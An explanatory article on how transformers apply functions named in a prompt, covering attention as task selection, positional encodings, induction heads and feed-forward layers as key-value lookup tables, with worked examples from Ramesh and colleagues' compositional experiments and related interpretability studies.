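# Attention as task selector and feed-forward layers as lookup tables: how transformers apply functions given in a prompt

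## What does a transformer have to do to apply a function named in its prompt?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Transformers*, 2025). Training fixes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into a prediction. With the same weights, the network can translate a sentence, summarise it or rewrite it as a legal notice, depending on the prompt. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model does a task specified by an instruction or examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights.

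A model given examples of a task has to infer which task they illustrate, while an instruction can name the task directly. Suppose the task is always a one-to-one mapping of the letters a, b and c onto themselves. There are six such mappings. A prompt with one worked example, b → c, rules out four of them and leaves two: a cycle S that sends a to b, b to c and c to a, and a swap W that exchanges b and c and leaves a alone. The model needs another example, such as a → a, to identify W. If the prompt contains the name W instead, the model has nothing to infer, provided that training has tied the name to the mapping. Naming is therefore the simpler case to study, and a model that infers a task from examples still has to carry it out.

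### The parts of a transformer

The network first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Each position in the sequence then has one vector, the residual stream, which starts as that embedding. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result to it. The original embedding therefore stays in the sum, and later layers can still use it unless some layer subtracts it out.

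Attention layers and feed-forward layers alternate. An attention layer consists of one or more heads, and at every position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To update the current position, the head takes the dot product of the current query with the key at each position. This gives every position a score, and the head turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If q is the current query and k_j the key at position j, the weight on position j is

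exp(q · k_j) / Σ_m exp(q · k_m)

where the sum runs over all the positions in play (practical models first divide the scores by a constant). With three positions and scores of 3, 0 and 0, the weights come to about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The head then multiplies each position's value by its weight, adds up the products and writes the sum into the current position's residual stream. At these weights it has more or less copied the value from the position that scored 3. A causal mask limits the whole calculation to the current position and earlier ones, because a model that is learning to predict the next token must not have that token among its inputs.

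The formula does not depend on a token's position. In a model with one attention layer and no positional information, the prompts W S W a and S W W a would produce the same weighted sum at the final a, because they contain the same four tokens. But the correct next token is a after W S W a and b after S W W a, since the first prompt starts with W and the second with S. Transformers therefore use a positional encoding, which is information about a token's position that the model adds to the embedding or uses in the attention scores.

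The feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), consists of two matrices with a nonlinearity between them. The first matrix turns the vector at a position into a longer list of numbers, the hidden units. The nonlinearity sets the negative ones to zero or close to it, and the second matrix turns the result back into a vector of the original length, which the layer adds to the residual stream. The layer processes each position separately, so at position 4 it has no access to information from position 1 unless an attention layer has moved it there.

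After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The vector at position 4, for example, gives the prediction for position 5. To generate text, the program that runs the model picks a token from the prediction at the last position, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Each new token therefore takes one pass through the network.

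### The experiments of Ramesh and colleagues

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, start from a small puzzle: what is the sum of the digits of the square of the cube of 8? When the user wanted the answer step by step, a language model wrote out 512, then 262,144, then the correct result, 19. When the user wanted the answer directly, the model gave 1. The question chains three familiar functions in a combination that is unlikely to occur in the training data. But with a model that has trained on huge amounts of web text, it is unclear whether it combined functions it had learned or recalled something similar. The team therefore trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial language in which they controlled every combination. ("Autoregressive", in the paper's title, refers to generation one token at a time.)

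A prompt in this language opens with task tokens, each naming a function, and continues with six data tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10, with repeats allowed. If the task tokens name the functions F₁ to F_L and the data string is x, the correct final result is F_L(… F₂(F₁(x))), so the functions apply in the order the prompt lists them. The prompt contains only the functions' names, so the model has to learn in training what each function does to a data token.

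The functions come from two families. A bijection replaces each data token according to a fixed one-to-one table, which is the same at all six positions, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 of these. A permutation reorders the tokens without changing them, and there are 6! = 720 of these. The mapping S from above is a bijection on three letters that turns the string a a b into b b c, while a permutation that reverses the string turns it into b a a. Both families output a string of data tokens, so the output can serve as input to the next function. Applying two bijections in a row is equivalent to applying a single bijection, and the same holds for permutations.

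Most of the experiments chain five functions. The prompt has five slots for task tokens, and each slot has four functions of its own. All slots also share the identity, which changes nothing and so allows chains of fewer than five functions. That gives 5 × 4 + 1 = 21 functions. A composition is in-order if every slot holds one of its own functions or the identity, and there are 5⁵ = 3,125 of those. If any slot can hold any of the 21 functions, there are 21⁵ = 4,084,101 compositions. Almost all of these are out-of-order, meaning at least one slot holds a function that belongs to another slot. The number of such slots is called the displacement.

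Ramesh and colleagues tied functions to slots to imitate an incidental restriction in real training data. Web text mostly shows multiplication of numbers with one to three digits, and models trained on such text fail at longer numbers. Similarly, a model that sees a function only in slot 2 could learn to apply it in any position or only in the second. In a variation on the design, all five slots share the same four functions, which removes the restriction.

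No training set contains all the compositions. One type, called "random", is a random sample of the in-order compositions, with as few as 25 in some runs. Another, "base", contains only the 21 chains in which at most one slot holds something other than the identity, so a model trained on it encounters every function but never two of them combined. When the team tests a model on the compositions left out of its training set, the results depend heavily on the training set and on the format of the answer.

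The answer follows the data tokens in one of two formats. In the step-by-step format, the model outputs the result of each function in turn and can read each intermediate result back as input for the next function. With five functions and six data tokens, this takes thirty output tokens. In the direct format, the model outputs only the six tokens of the final result, so it has to apply all five functions within a single forward pass for each token.

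The network is nanoGPT, a compact public implementation, with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, vectors of length 120 and 480 hidden units per feed-forward layer. Judging by its matrix sizes, it has about two million weights, which is tiny for a language model. It adds a learned positional encoding to the input embeddings. The team chose 12 layers mainly to give the direct format its best chance. To study the mechanism, they also trained a single-layer version, which is enough for in-order compositions in the step-by-step format.

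Each training run used 100,000 sequences. The team went through them 100 times in batches of 512, which comes to just under 20,000 updates of the weights, with a learning rate that fell from 0.0003 to 0.00006. The objective was ordinary next-token prediction. For a sequence x₁ … x_T, training minimises

−Σ log p(x_{t+1} | x₁ … x_t)

summed over t from 1 to T − 1, which penalises the model at every position for the probability it failed to give to the token that actually came next. Functions and task tokens play no special part in this formula. The six data tokens are random, so no set of weights can predict them better than one time in ten, whereas the outputs follow with certainty from what comes before them. To test a composition, the team ran the trained model on 1,000 data strings and took the average accuracy over the last six tokens, so blind guessing scores about 10%.

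### The same token, two different functions

In their mathematical analysis, Ramesh and colleagues cut the prompt down to three task tokens and one data token. With the mappings S and W, such a prompt could be W, S, W, a. The first W leaves a as it is, S turns a into b, and the second W turns b into c. In the step-by-step format, the model must therefore generate a, b, c.

| Position | Token at that position | Function due | Correct next token |
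|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | W, named at position 1 | a |
| 5 | a | S, named at position 2 | b |
| 6 | b | W, named at position 3 | c |

Positions 4 and 5 hold the same token, but the model must continue with *a* after one and *b* after the other, so it can't rely on the current token alone. Knowing which functions the prompt contains isn't enough either, because the same three task tokens precede both positions. The problem of selection is to determine, at each position, which of the named functions to apply.

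After a model has identified at position 5 that it must apply S, it still needs the fact that S maps a to b. The prompt doesn't contain that fact, so it has to come from the weights. Retrieving it is the problem of execution.

Instead of selecting a function and then executing it, a model could in principle store a separate answer for every complete chain. With two functions and three slots there are only eight chains, so the small example would not reveal this strategy. In the five-slot design, it needs 3,125 × 10 = 31,250 entries, one for each in-order composition and data token, and most of those compositions never occurred in training. A model that selects and then executes needs only the outputs for 21 × 10 = 210 pairs of function and data token, all of which a few dozen well-mixed compositions can cover. Success on compositions outside the training set is informative because stored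 answers to complete chains cannot explain it.

The direct format makes the small example harder because the model must write c immediately after the prompt, without the intermediate a and b. The chain W, S, W is equivalent to a single mapping that sends a to c, b to a and c to b, which is the reverse of S. The model can't work this out from the three names alone.

In this example, W appears in two slots, which the main design permits only in out-of-order compositions. The example also has only one data token, so the function's input is always at the current position. With six data tokens and a bijection, the input is five positions earlier, because the model writes the six results one after another and predicts each from the position before it. Attention then has to fetch a data token as well as a task token.

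### Attention selects, the feed-forward layer executes

Ramesh and colleagues hypothesize that the attention layers select the function and the feed-forward layers apply it. In the example, an attention head at position 5 attends to position 2 and copies the identity of S into the residual stream, which already contains a. The feed-forward layer receives both and adds what is needed to turn them into b. Positional encodings can steer the head to the right task token, and the hidden units can act as a lookup table with one entry for each pair of function and data token.

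Part of this follows from the architecture. Only attention moves information between positions, so in any transformer that solves the task, an attention head must bring position 5 the information that S is the function to apply. The rest depends on what the network learns. A deeper network might first expand the name S, at position 2, into a representation of its whole table, then use attention to carry that table to position 5 and look up the entry for a there. Much of the execution would then happen before the selection. A network might also spread a single function over several layers. The hypothesis therefore needs evidence from trained models, not just a demonstration that the proposed division of work is possible.

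Ramesh, Khona and colleagues have stated with varying confidence the hypothesis that attention layers select the capability and feed-forward layers execute it. The abstract of the first version of *How Capable Can a Transformer Become?*, released in November 2023, omits the hypothesis and gives only the finding that attention layers in the latter half of the model are "critical to compositionality". In a February 2024 revision, Ramesh and colleagues assert the hypothesis outright. They do the same in the abstract of the July 2024 conference paper, but in the abstract on the proceedings page they write that the attention layers "seem to select" the capability. The more cautious wording fits the body of the paper better, where they write that their measurements suggest this mechanism.

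## How can position tell an attention head which task token to read?

A one-layer transformer can solve the step-by-step task for every combination of functions. Ramesh and colleagues prove this in their Theorem C.1 by writing out suitable weights. They don't claim that training arrives at these weights, but the proof shows how an attention layer can find the right task token by position alone.

### Matching position vectors

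The proof uses the short prompt with three task tokens and one data token, such as W, S, W, a from the running example. Each position starts with a column of numbers in two parts. The first part has one coordinate for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token at that position and 0 for the rest. The second part is a vector for the position. If the token coordinates are in the order a, b, c, S, W and the position vector has three coordinates, the column at position 1 is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0). The 1 before the bar stands for W, and the three numbers after the bar are the position vector p₁.

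The attention layer computes

Attn(Z) = (KZ)(M ⊙ ZᵀQZ)

where Z is the matrix of all the columns and ZᵀQZ is the table of scores between every pair of positions. M is the causal mask, and the entry-by-entry product ⊙ with M sets the scores of later positions to zero. The matrix Q combines the usual query and key matrices. The matrix K, in spite of its letter, does the work of the value matrix.

Q is zero on the token coordinates and the identity on the position coordinates. The score between two positions is therefore the dot product of their position vectors, whatever tokens they hold. The table of scores equals PᵀP, where P is the matrix with columns p₁ to p₆. K keeps the coordinates of the task tokens and sets everything else to zero, so the layer can copy only task tokens.

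That leaves the choice of position vectors. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and then use the same three again: p₄ = p₁, p₅ = p₂ and p₆ = p₃. Two positions with the same vector have a score of 1, and all other pairs have a score of 0. (The text of the proof prints the rule as pᵢ = pᵢ₊₄. That must be a misprint for pᵢ = pᵢ₊₃, because it would leave position 4 without a partner and contradict the matrix PᵀP in the theorem.) The scores at the three positions from which the model generates its answer are:

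| Current position | 1 (W) | 2 (S) | 3 (W) | 4 (a) | 5 (a) | 6 (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | masked | masked |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | masked |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every position matches itself as well as its task token. The self-match adds nothing at positions 4 to 6, because K turns the data tokens there into zeros. The layer's output at position 4 is therefore exactly W, and adding it to the residual stream gives a + W. Position 5 ends up with a + S and position 6 with b + W. In the token coordinates, these sums are (1, 0, 0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 1). Positions 4 and 5 started with the same token but now hold different vectors. At positions 1 to 3, each task token adds a second copy of itself, but the model's predictions there aren't needed.

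If the prompt is instead S, W, W, a, the scores stay the same, but position 1 now holds S, so position 4 receives a + S. A single attention layer cannot make this distinction without positional information.

### From the proof to a working attention layer

Ramesh and colleagues simplify the architecture in three ways for the proof. One is linear attention, which uses the scores directly as weights. An ordinary attention layer turns the scores into weights with softmax, the exponential formula from the previous section.

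Suppose matching positions score 5 before the softmax and all others score 0. Position 4 can attend to four positions, and two of them match: position 1 and position 4 itself. Each match gets a weight of e⁵ / (2e⁵ + 2), or about 0.497, and each of the other two gets about 0.003. The value at position 4 is zero, so the task token arrives at about half its size, and the value matrix has to double it to restore the sum a + W. The same doubling works almost as well at positions 5 and 6, where the matching weights are 0.495 and 0.493.

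The waste comes from comparing the position vectors directly with each other. An ordinary head has separate query and key matrices, so the query at position 4 can match the key at position 1 without matching the key at position 4. With the same scores, position 1 gets a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or about 0.98, and no doubling is necessary. Longer prompts need higher scores because each added position takes some of the weight. Among 40 positions, a single match with a score of 5 gets a weight of only 0.79, while a score of 10 gives 0.998.

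The proof also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position before every attention and feed-forward layer in the trained network. Rescaling changes the size of a sum like a + W, but one can still tell from the result which two tokens went into it.

The third simplification is that the proof concatenates token and position vectors, whereas the trained network adds them. Addition gives the same result if the two use separate coordinates, and the network's 120 coordinates are enough for this. The main design has 31 tokens (21 functions and 10 data tokens) and sequences of 41 positions, so giving each token and each position its own coordinate would take only 72.

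### Where the task token stands in the full design

In the short prompt, the right task token is always three positions back: position 4 reads position 1, position 5 reads position 2, and position 6 reads position 3. A head that simply attended three positions back would therefore work as well as the one in the proof. The full design, with five task tokens and six data tokens, distinguishes between these two heads.

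The task tokens occupy positions 1 to 5 and the data tokens positions 6 to 11. The results follow in blocks of six, and the appendix that sets out the sequences mentions no separators between the blocks. The model predicts each token from the position before it, so it generates the first block from positions 11 to 16, the second from positions 17 to 22, and so on. For bijections, the distances are as follows:

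| Step | Current positions | Position of the task token | Distance to the task token | Distance to the data token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11–16 | 1 | 10–15 | 5 |
| 2 | 17–22 | 2 | 15–20 | 5 |
| 3 | 23–28 | 3 | 20–25 | 5 |
| 4 | 29–34 | 4 | 25–30 | 5 |
| 5 | 35–40 | 5 | 30–35 | 5 |

A head that always attends five positions back can fetch the data token, but a head with a fixed offset can't fetch the task token, because the task token's distance varies from 10 to 35 positions.

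A more flexible rule, in which each distance has its own score, fails too. At position 17, the head should read the task token at position 2, which is 15 positions back, rather than the one at position 1, which is 16 back, so a distance of 15 has to score higher than a distance of 16. At position 18, the head should still read position 2, now 16 back, rather than position 3, which is 15 back, so 16 has to score higher than 15. These requirements contradict each other, so a head whose scores depend on distance alone cannot select the right task token at every position.

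Sharing position vectors doesn't carry over neatly to the full design either, because positions 11 to 16 would all have to share the vector p₁. Under softmax, position 11 would then match two positions (position 1 and itself), while position 16 would match seven. The weight on the task token would fall from about 1/2 to about 1/7 within a single step, and no fixed rescaling by the value matrix could correct for both. Separate query and key matrices avoid this problem because six different queries can all match the key at position 1.

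### Absolute, relative and rotary encodings

Ramesh and colleagues' network uses an absolute encoding, in which each position has its own learned vector. This lets a head implement any list of instructions such as "from position 17, read position 2". If the position vectors are perpendicular, the query-key matrix is a sum with one term for each entry in the list. The full design needs 30 entries for the task tokens, one for each position from 11 to 40, and another 30 in a second head for the data tokens.

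A relative encoding makes the attention score depend on the distance between two positions. "Read five positions back" is then one rule that applies throughout the sequence, instead of 30 separate rules. But the head can no longer directly select position 2 by its absolute position.

Most current language models use rotary encoding, a variety of relative encoding. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls it the most common strategy for the standard forms of attention. It treats the coordinates of each query and key as a list of pairs and regards each pair as a point in a plane. As the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains, the encoding then rotates each point by an angle that is a multiple of the token's position. Every pair has its own rate of rotation θ. For a query at position i and a key at position j, one pair contributes

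|q| |k| cos(δ + (i − j)θ)

to the score, where δ is the angle between the query and the key before rotation. Each rotation depends on an absolute position, but only the difference i − j is left in the score.

With θ = 1 (in radians), a head can favour a distance of 5 by setting δ to −5. The cosine is then 1 at a distance of 5 and 0.54 at distances of 4 and 6. But at a distance of 11 it is back up to 0.96, because the rotation has nearly come full circle, so the head needs pairs with other rates to rule that distance out. A pair with θ = 0.001 rotates by only 0.03 between distances of 5 and 35, so its contribution depends almost entirely on δ, that is, on which tokens are at the two positions.

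Trained models seem to use this difference between fast and slow pairs. *Round and Round We Go!* (Barbero et al., 2024) found that Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, uses the fastest rotations to build sharp positional patterns. Overall, the model relies much more on the slowest rotations, which Barbero and colleagues suspect carry information about meaning. They also dispute the common belief that rotary encoding is useful mainly because it weakens the influence of distant tokens. For the task here, the positional patterns would suit the head that fetches the data token, but the head that fetches the task token would need something besides distance.

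A head could use position in at least two ways. In Ramesh and colleagues' in-order compositions, each slot has its own functions, so every task token except the identity function reveals its slot. One way is therefore to score functions from slot 2 highly at distances of 15 to 20, functions from slot 3 at 20 to 25, and so on. Rotary encoding allows this because δ can differ between task tokens. But such a head would make mistakes on out-of-order compositions, where a function from slot 2 may appear in slot 4.

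The model could instead reconstruct the absolute positions first. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, draw on an earlier theorem that one transformer layer can do this without positional encoding, provided that the sequence opens with a start marker. Because of the causal mask, a head at position t that spreads its attention evenly gives the start marker a weight of 1/t, and a feed-forward layer can work out t from that weight. A later layer can then use the result as it would use an absolute encoding. The argument from distances therefore rules out selection by position in the first layer of such a model, but not in later layers.

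### Selection by content

A head can also find a token by what it is, or by what stands next to it. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) defines the two kinds of behaviour by what happens to a head's scores when one shuffles the keys among the earlier positions. The head acts positionally on that input if the scores stay where they were, and symbolically if they move with the keys. A head can meet both definitions only if it scores all earlier positions equally. The head in Theorem C.1 is purely positional. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) applies measures based on these definitions to a 12-layer transformer with rotary encoding and only one head per layer, which avoids interactions between heads in the same layer.

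The best-known example of selection by content is the induction head. It completes repeated patterns: after A B … A, it makes the model predict B. Wang and Sato describe the circuit in two steps, which take place in two different layers:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back from every position and copies what it finds. The position that holds B now also has a record that A came before it.
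2. At the second A, a head in the next layer forms a query that matches the record "A came before". It attends to the position that holds B and copies B to the current position.

The first step is positional, with a fixed distance of 1, while the second is symbolic and works at any distance. Ramesh and colleagues liken their construction to an induction head. Both copy information, but the head in the theorem finds its target by position, without comparing tokens.

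An induction head could select a task token if the prompt gave it something to match. Suppose the prompt numbered its functions, as in 1 W 2 S 3 W, and the model wrote the number of each step before carrying it out. After the model wrote 2, the head could find the earlier 2 and read the S that followed it, wherever the list appeared in the prompt. Ramesh and colleagues' sequences contain no such labels. Their data tokens are random and don't indicate which step is due, so a single-layer model has to determine the step from position.

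In *Anchor Function* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues design a family of tasks in which position helps much less. They train small transformers on sequences of nine numbers, one of which is an anchor, a token that specifies an operation. The anchor can appear anywhere except at the end. In the simplest task, the anchor is 3 and the correct output is the number that follows it. For the sequence 12, 33, 14, 3, 42, 22, 32, 20, 28, the answer is 42. In other versions, there are ten anchors and the anchor a means "add a to the next number", or two anchors in a row specify two operations to compose. The version closest to what an induction head does lists four anchors, each followed by a number, and then repeats one of the anchors. The model has to return the number that followed that anchor the first time.

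The team also had to prevent the model from memorising which number is the answer at which position, so they split the combinations of number and position between training and test by the number's remainder after division by 8. A number that can follow the anchor at position 5 in training never does so in the test.

A transformer with two layers learned the simplest task and a transformer with one layer failed. The reason lies in how attention scores work. In the first layer, the key at the position of 42 comes from the number 42 and its position, and contains no trace of the 3 before it. The head at the last position has no way to recognise 42 as the number it needs. With two layers, Zhang and colleagues found a division into two operations:

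- The first layer shifts. Every position attends one position back, so the position that holds 42 also receives the 3. This pattern comes from the positional encoding and stays the same for every input.
- The second layer broadcasts. The position where 3 and 42 have come together sends its content to all later positions, including the last one, where the model gives its answer. This pattern moves with the anchor.

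The first feed-forward layer, which sits between the two attention layers, turns the vectors at the other positions until they are nearly parallel to one another and leaves the combined vector nearly perpendicular to them. This makes the combined vector easy for the second attention layer to pick out.

Two interventions support this account. When the team replaced the first layer's attention with an exact shift by one position, the predictions remained correct. When they built the shift into a one-layer model by hand, the model could easily fit the task. They also trained a model with two anchors, where 3 indicated the next number and 4 the one after that. One head in the first layer learned to shift by one position and the other by two. The model thus uses distance to join an anchor to its number, since that distance is fixed, and content to find the pair.

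The team found heads with similar patterns in Llama 2, a large language model from Meta. Shifts were more common in the early layers and broadcasts in the late ones. This evidence is weaker because it shows where the heads attend on an example prompt, but not whether the model depends on those attention patterns.

### Prompts of other lengths

An absolute encoding has a separate vector for every position, and the model must learn during training what to do with each. To see how this affects the previous-token head, Wang and Sato compared two-layer transformers with absolute and relative encodings, trained on sequences of 256 tokens. In these sequences, certain trigger tokens are always followed by a fixed partner, which gives the model a reason to develop an induction head. Wang and Sato then checked in the weights, for each position or token, whether the first layer's strongest association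 was with the position just before.

The model with relative encoding learned more than 90% of the correct associations. The model with absolute encoding failed to learn most of the associations beyond position 128, even though its training sequences were twice that long. If a trigger first appears in the second half of such a sequence, this model doesn't connect it with its paired token and predicts wrongly when the trigger appears again.

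A theorem that Wang and Sato take from Bietti and colleagues offers an explanation. After one step of training on each weight matrix, the strength of the association between position t and position t − 1 is roughly proportional to 1/t times the probability that the first trigger is at t − 1. The association for position 200 is therefore at most a tenth as strong as the one for position 20, if the trigger is equally likely at both. With a relative encoding, examples from all positions strengthen the same association.

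In Wang and Sato's construction, however, the relative model ties the rule "one position back" to each token it knows, so the rule does not apply to tokens that were absent from training, whereas the absolute model ties it to positions and can handle unfamiliar tokens. The absolute model's weakness at late positions matters less in Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, because their sequences have only 41 tokens and a fixed layout, so each training sequence trains every entry in the list.

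Adding a sixth function to their prompt would take both encodings beyond what training covered. The data tokens and results would shift one position later. A head that had learned the absolute list would still read the right task token at the first five of the six positions in each of steps 1 to 5, but at the last position of steps 1 to 4 it would move on to the next function too early. The list has no entry for position 41, where step 5 ends, or for positions 42 to 47, from which the model would generate step 6, because the model never had to predict anything from those positions in training. A head with a relative encoding could still fetch the data token, which would remain five positions back. But the task tokens would now be 11 to 41 positions away, and in training the head never had to read a task token from more than 35 positions away.

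## How can a feed-forward layer store a function and compute it?

In the proof by Ramesh and colleagues, the attention layer leaves the sums a + W at position 4, a + S at position 5 and b + W at position 6. The feed-forward layer then has to turn these sums into a, b and c, using what its weights store about S and W.

### Keys and values in the weights

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write a feed-forward layer as

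FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

where x is the vector at one position, f is the nonlinearity, and K and V are matrices with one row for each hidden unit. With kᵢ and vᵢ for the rows of unit i, the same formula reads

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each unit takes the dot product of the input with its key kᵢ, which acts as a pattern to match. If f is ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the unit adds nothing to the layer's output when the dot product is negative. When it is positive, the unit adds its value vᵢ in proportion to the dot product.

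Attention heads also have keys and values, but they compute them from each prompt's tokens, whereas a feed-forward layer's keys and values are fixed weights. (The feed-forward K is also a different matrix from the K in the attention half of the proof.) The softmax in an attention head makes the attention weights add up to 1, so the head always copies something. A feed-forward layer has no such constraint, so several units can contribute at full strength, and the layer writes nothing if no key matches.

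Geva and colleagues count 8d² weights in the two feed-forward matrices of each layer in a typical transformer with vectors of length d, and 4d² in attention. The feed-forward matrices therefore hold two-thirds of the layer's weights, so most of the room for storing information is there.

### What the keys of a language model match

The formula is only a way of writing the layer down and holds even for random weights, so it isn't evidence that the keys match anything meaningful. Geva and colleagues checked whether they do in a language model with 16 layers and 247 million weights, which other researchers had trained on over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each layer has 4,096 hidden units, so the model has 65,536 keys in total.

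The team picked ten keys at random from each layer, 160 in total. For each key, they ran the model on every sentence in the training set, cut off after each word in turn, and kept the 25 openings that activated the key most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the openings. One key in layer 1 matched text ending in "substitutes". A key in layer 13 matched text ending in a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 matched text about television shows. Layers 1 to 9 mostly had surface patterns, such as a shared last word, while layers 10 to 16 had more patterns based on meaning.

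Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the model's output matrix, which turns it into a ranking of next words. They then compared the top word with the word that followed the key's strongest trigger. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never agreed. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from a random choice among some 270,000 tokens. The values in the lower layers may be in a form that only later layers can use, in which case this method would miss what they store.

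The evidence for the keys is weak because the students read only 25 of the many openings that activate each unit. On 4,000 openings from the validation set, the team found that between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer were active. An average unit is therefore active on at least a tenth of all text, or roughly ten million openings in this training set. A label such as "television shows" describes the unit's strongest matches, but the unit also contributes to a great many predictions that have nothing to do with television.

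The layers also produced most of their predictions by combining units. In at least 68% of the examples, the top word of a layer's total output differed from the top word of every unit in it. When a unit's top word matched the layer's, the word was a common one like "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the input text had fewer than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual units may store very common patterns whole, while other predictions need many units together.

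### A comparison with sparse autoencoders

Because single units take part in so many predictions, many researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) asked whether these features are easier to interpret than the model's own hidden units.

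A comparison of sparse autoencoders with the models' own hidden units covered five language models, from Pythia-70M to Gemma-2-9B, and used a standard set of automatic measures. One measure tests whether a simple classifier trained on a few features can detect a property such as the sentiment of a text. On this measure, the sparse autoencoder scored 0.846 in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and the hidden units scored 0.827. In Llama-3.1-8B the scores were 0.879 and 0.876. The hidden units did better on a measure of redundancy, which counts how many features a simple concept like "starts with S" is split into. Human judges found features with a recognisable concept about as easily among the hidden units as among the sparse autoencoder's features.

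This supports the key-value reading less than it may seem to. A version of Gemma-2-2B with random weights scored 0.798 on the same classifier test, so most of the score doesn't depend on anything the model learned. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active hidden units at each token, those units accounted for 16% of the variance in the layer's output in Gemma-2-2B and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. These layers spread their output over many more than ten units, much as the Wikipedia model did.

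Ye and colleagues also looked at transcoders, which learn to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input through a sparse hidden layer. Most transcoder features had no close counterpart among the original units. They suspect that the transcoder creates features that the original layer doesn't have. But the original units may each mix several features, which the transcoder separates. The mismatch alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

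### The lookup table in Theorem C.1

The feed-forward layer in Ramesh and colleagues' proof is a much cleaner memory than any of these because it has one hidden unit for each pair of data token and task token, and each unit is active only for that pair.

The key for the pair (x, F) has a weight of +1 on the data token x, −1 on every task token other than F, and 0 on F, the other data tokens and the position coordinates. The value for the pair is F(x) − x − F, where F(x) is the output token and the last F is the task token.

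With the mappings S (a to b, b to c, c to a) and W (a to a, b to c, c to b), the layer has six units. The middle columns of the table give the dot product of each key with the three sums, before ReLU.

| Unit | Key | At a + W | At a + S | At b + W | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, S) | a − W | 0 | 1 | −1 | b − a − S |
| (b, S) | b − W | −1 | 0 | 0 | c − b − S |
| (c, S) | c − W | −1 | 0 | −1 | a − c − S |
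| (a, W) | a − S | 1 | 0 | 0 | −W |
| (b, W) | b − S | 0 | −1 | 1 | c − b − W |
| (c, W) | c − S | 0 | −1 | 0 | b − c − W |

In each of the three columns exactly one unit has a positive number, and that number is 1. ReLU removes the rest, so the layer writes the value of that one unit, and the residual stream becomes:

- at position 4: (a + W) − W = a
- at position 5: (a + S) + (b − a − S) = b
- at position 6: (b + W) + (c − b − W) = c

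At positions 1 to 3, where the attention layer has doubled each task token, no key has a positive dot product with the input, so the feed-forward layer writes nothing there.

The final matrix gives the token in the residual stream a score of 1 and every other token 0. After the softmax, the right answer has a probability of e / (e + 4), or 0.40, in the five-token example and 0.08 in the main design, which has 31 tokens. It is still the most probable token, and multiplying the matrix's entries by ten would raise both probabilities above 0.99.

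The value subtracts x and F so that only F(x) remains. If the layer wrote F(x) without subtracting them, position 5 would hold a + S + b, with three tokens tied. Writing F(x) at double strength would also break the tie, but subtraction leaves only b, so another layer could add a new task token and apply the same table again. Ramesh and colleagues use this in their construction for the direct format, with one layer for each function in the chain.

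### Why the table needs a nonlinearity

Without ReLU, the two matrices would collapse into one, and each possible answer's score would be the sum of one contribution from the data token and one from the task token. That can't work even if the right answer only has to score highest. For input a, S gives b and W gives a, so replacing S with W has to raise a's score relative to b's. For input c, S gives a and W gives b, so the same replacement has to lower it. But the replacement changes the relative score by the same amount for both inputs, so it can't raise it for one and lower it for the other. With ReLU, a unit can respond to a and W together without responding to either alone.

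The negative weights make a unit respond to the combination by acting as a threshold. If the sum contains exactly one task token at full strength, subtracting all the other task tokens is the same as adding F and subtracting 1. The layer in the proof has no constant terms, so it can't subtract the 1 directly.

This depends on the task token arriving at nearly full strength. Suppose the attention layer delivers a + tW, with t less than 1. The unit (a, S) then has a dot product of 1 − t instead of 0, so it writes part of its own answer. The residual stream then contains a at strength t and b at strength 1 − t, so the right answer is stronger only if t is above ½. The two tie at exactly ½, which is why the value matrix has to double the task token when a softmax head delivers it at only half strength.

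With 21 functions the margin is narrower because every wrong function adds 1 − t to the score of the answer it gives. If four wrong functions map the current token to the same wrong answer, and no other wrong function maps it to the right one, the right answer wins only if 1 > 4(1 − t), which means t > ¾.

Many recent language models use a gated layer called SwiGLU. Each hidden unit computes two dot products, passes one through a smooth variant of ReLU, and multiplies it by the other. Such a unit can match a pair more directly, without negative weights. If one factor responds to a and the other to W, the product is zero unless both are present.

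### From one data token to six

Ramesh and colleagues say that the construction extends to several data tokens but don't show how. With six data tokens, attention also has to fetch the function's input, and the current position already holds another data token. If both data tokens occupied the same coordinates, two keys would match and the layer would write both answers.

One way around this is to copy the fetched token into ten separate coordinates, have the keys read it from there, and exclude those coordinates from the final prediction. The current token is still in the residual stream at strength 1, so the layer has to write F(x) at strength 2 to outweigh it. The number of units stays the same, and the ten extra coordinates fit easily into the network's 120.

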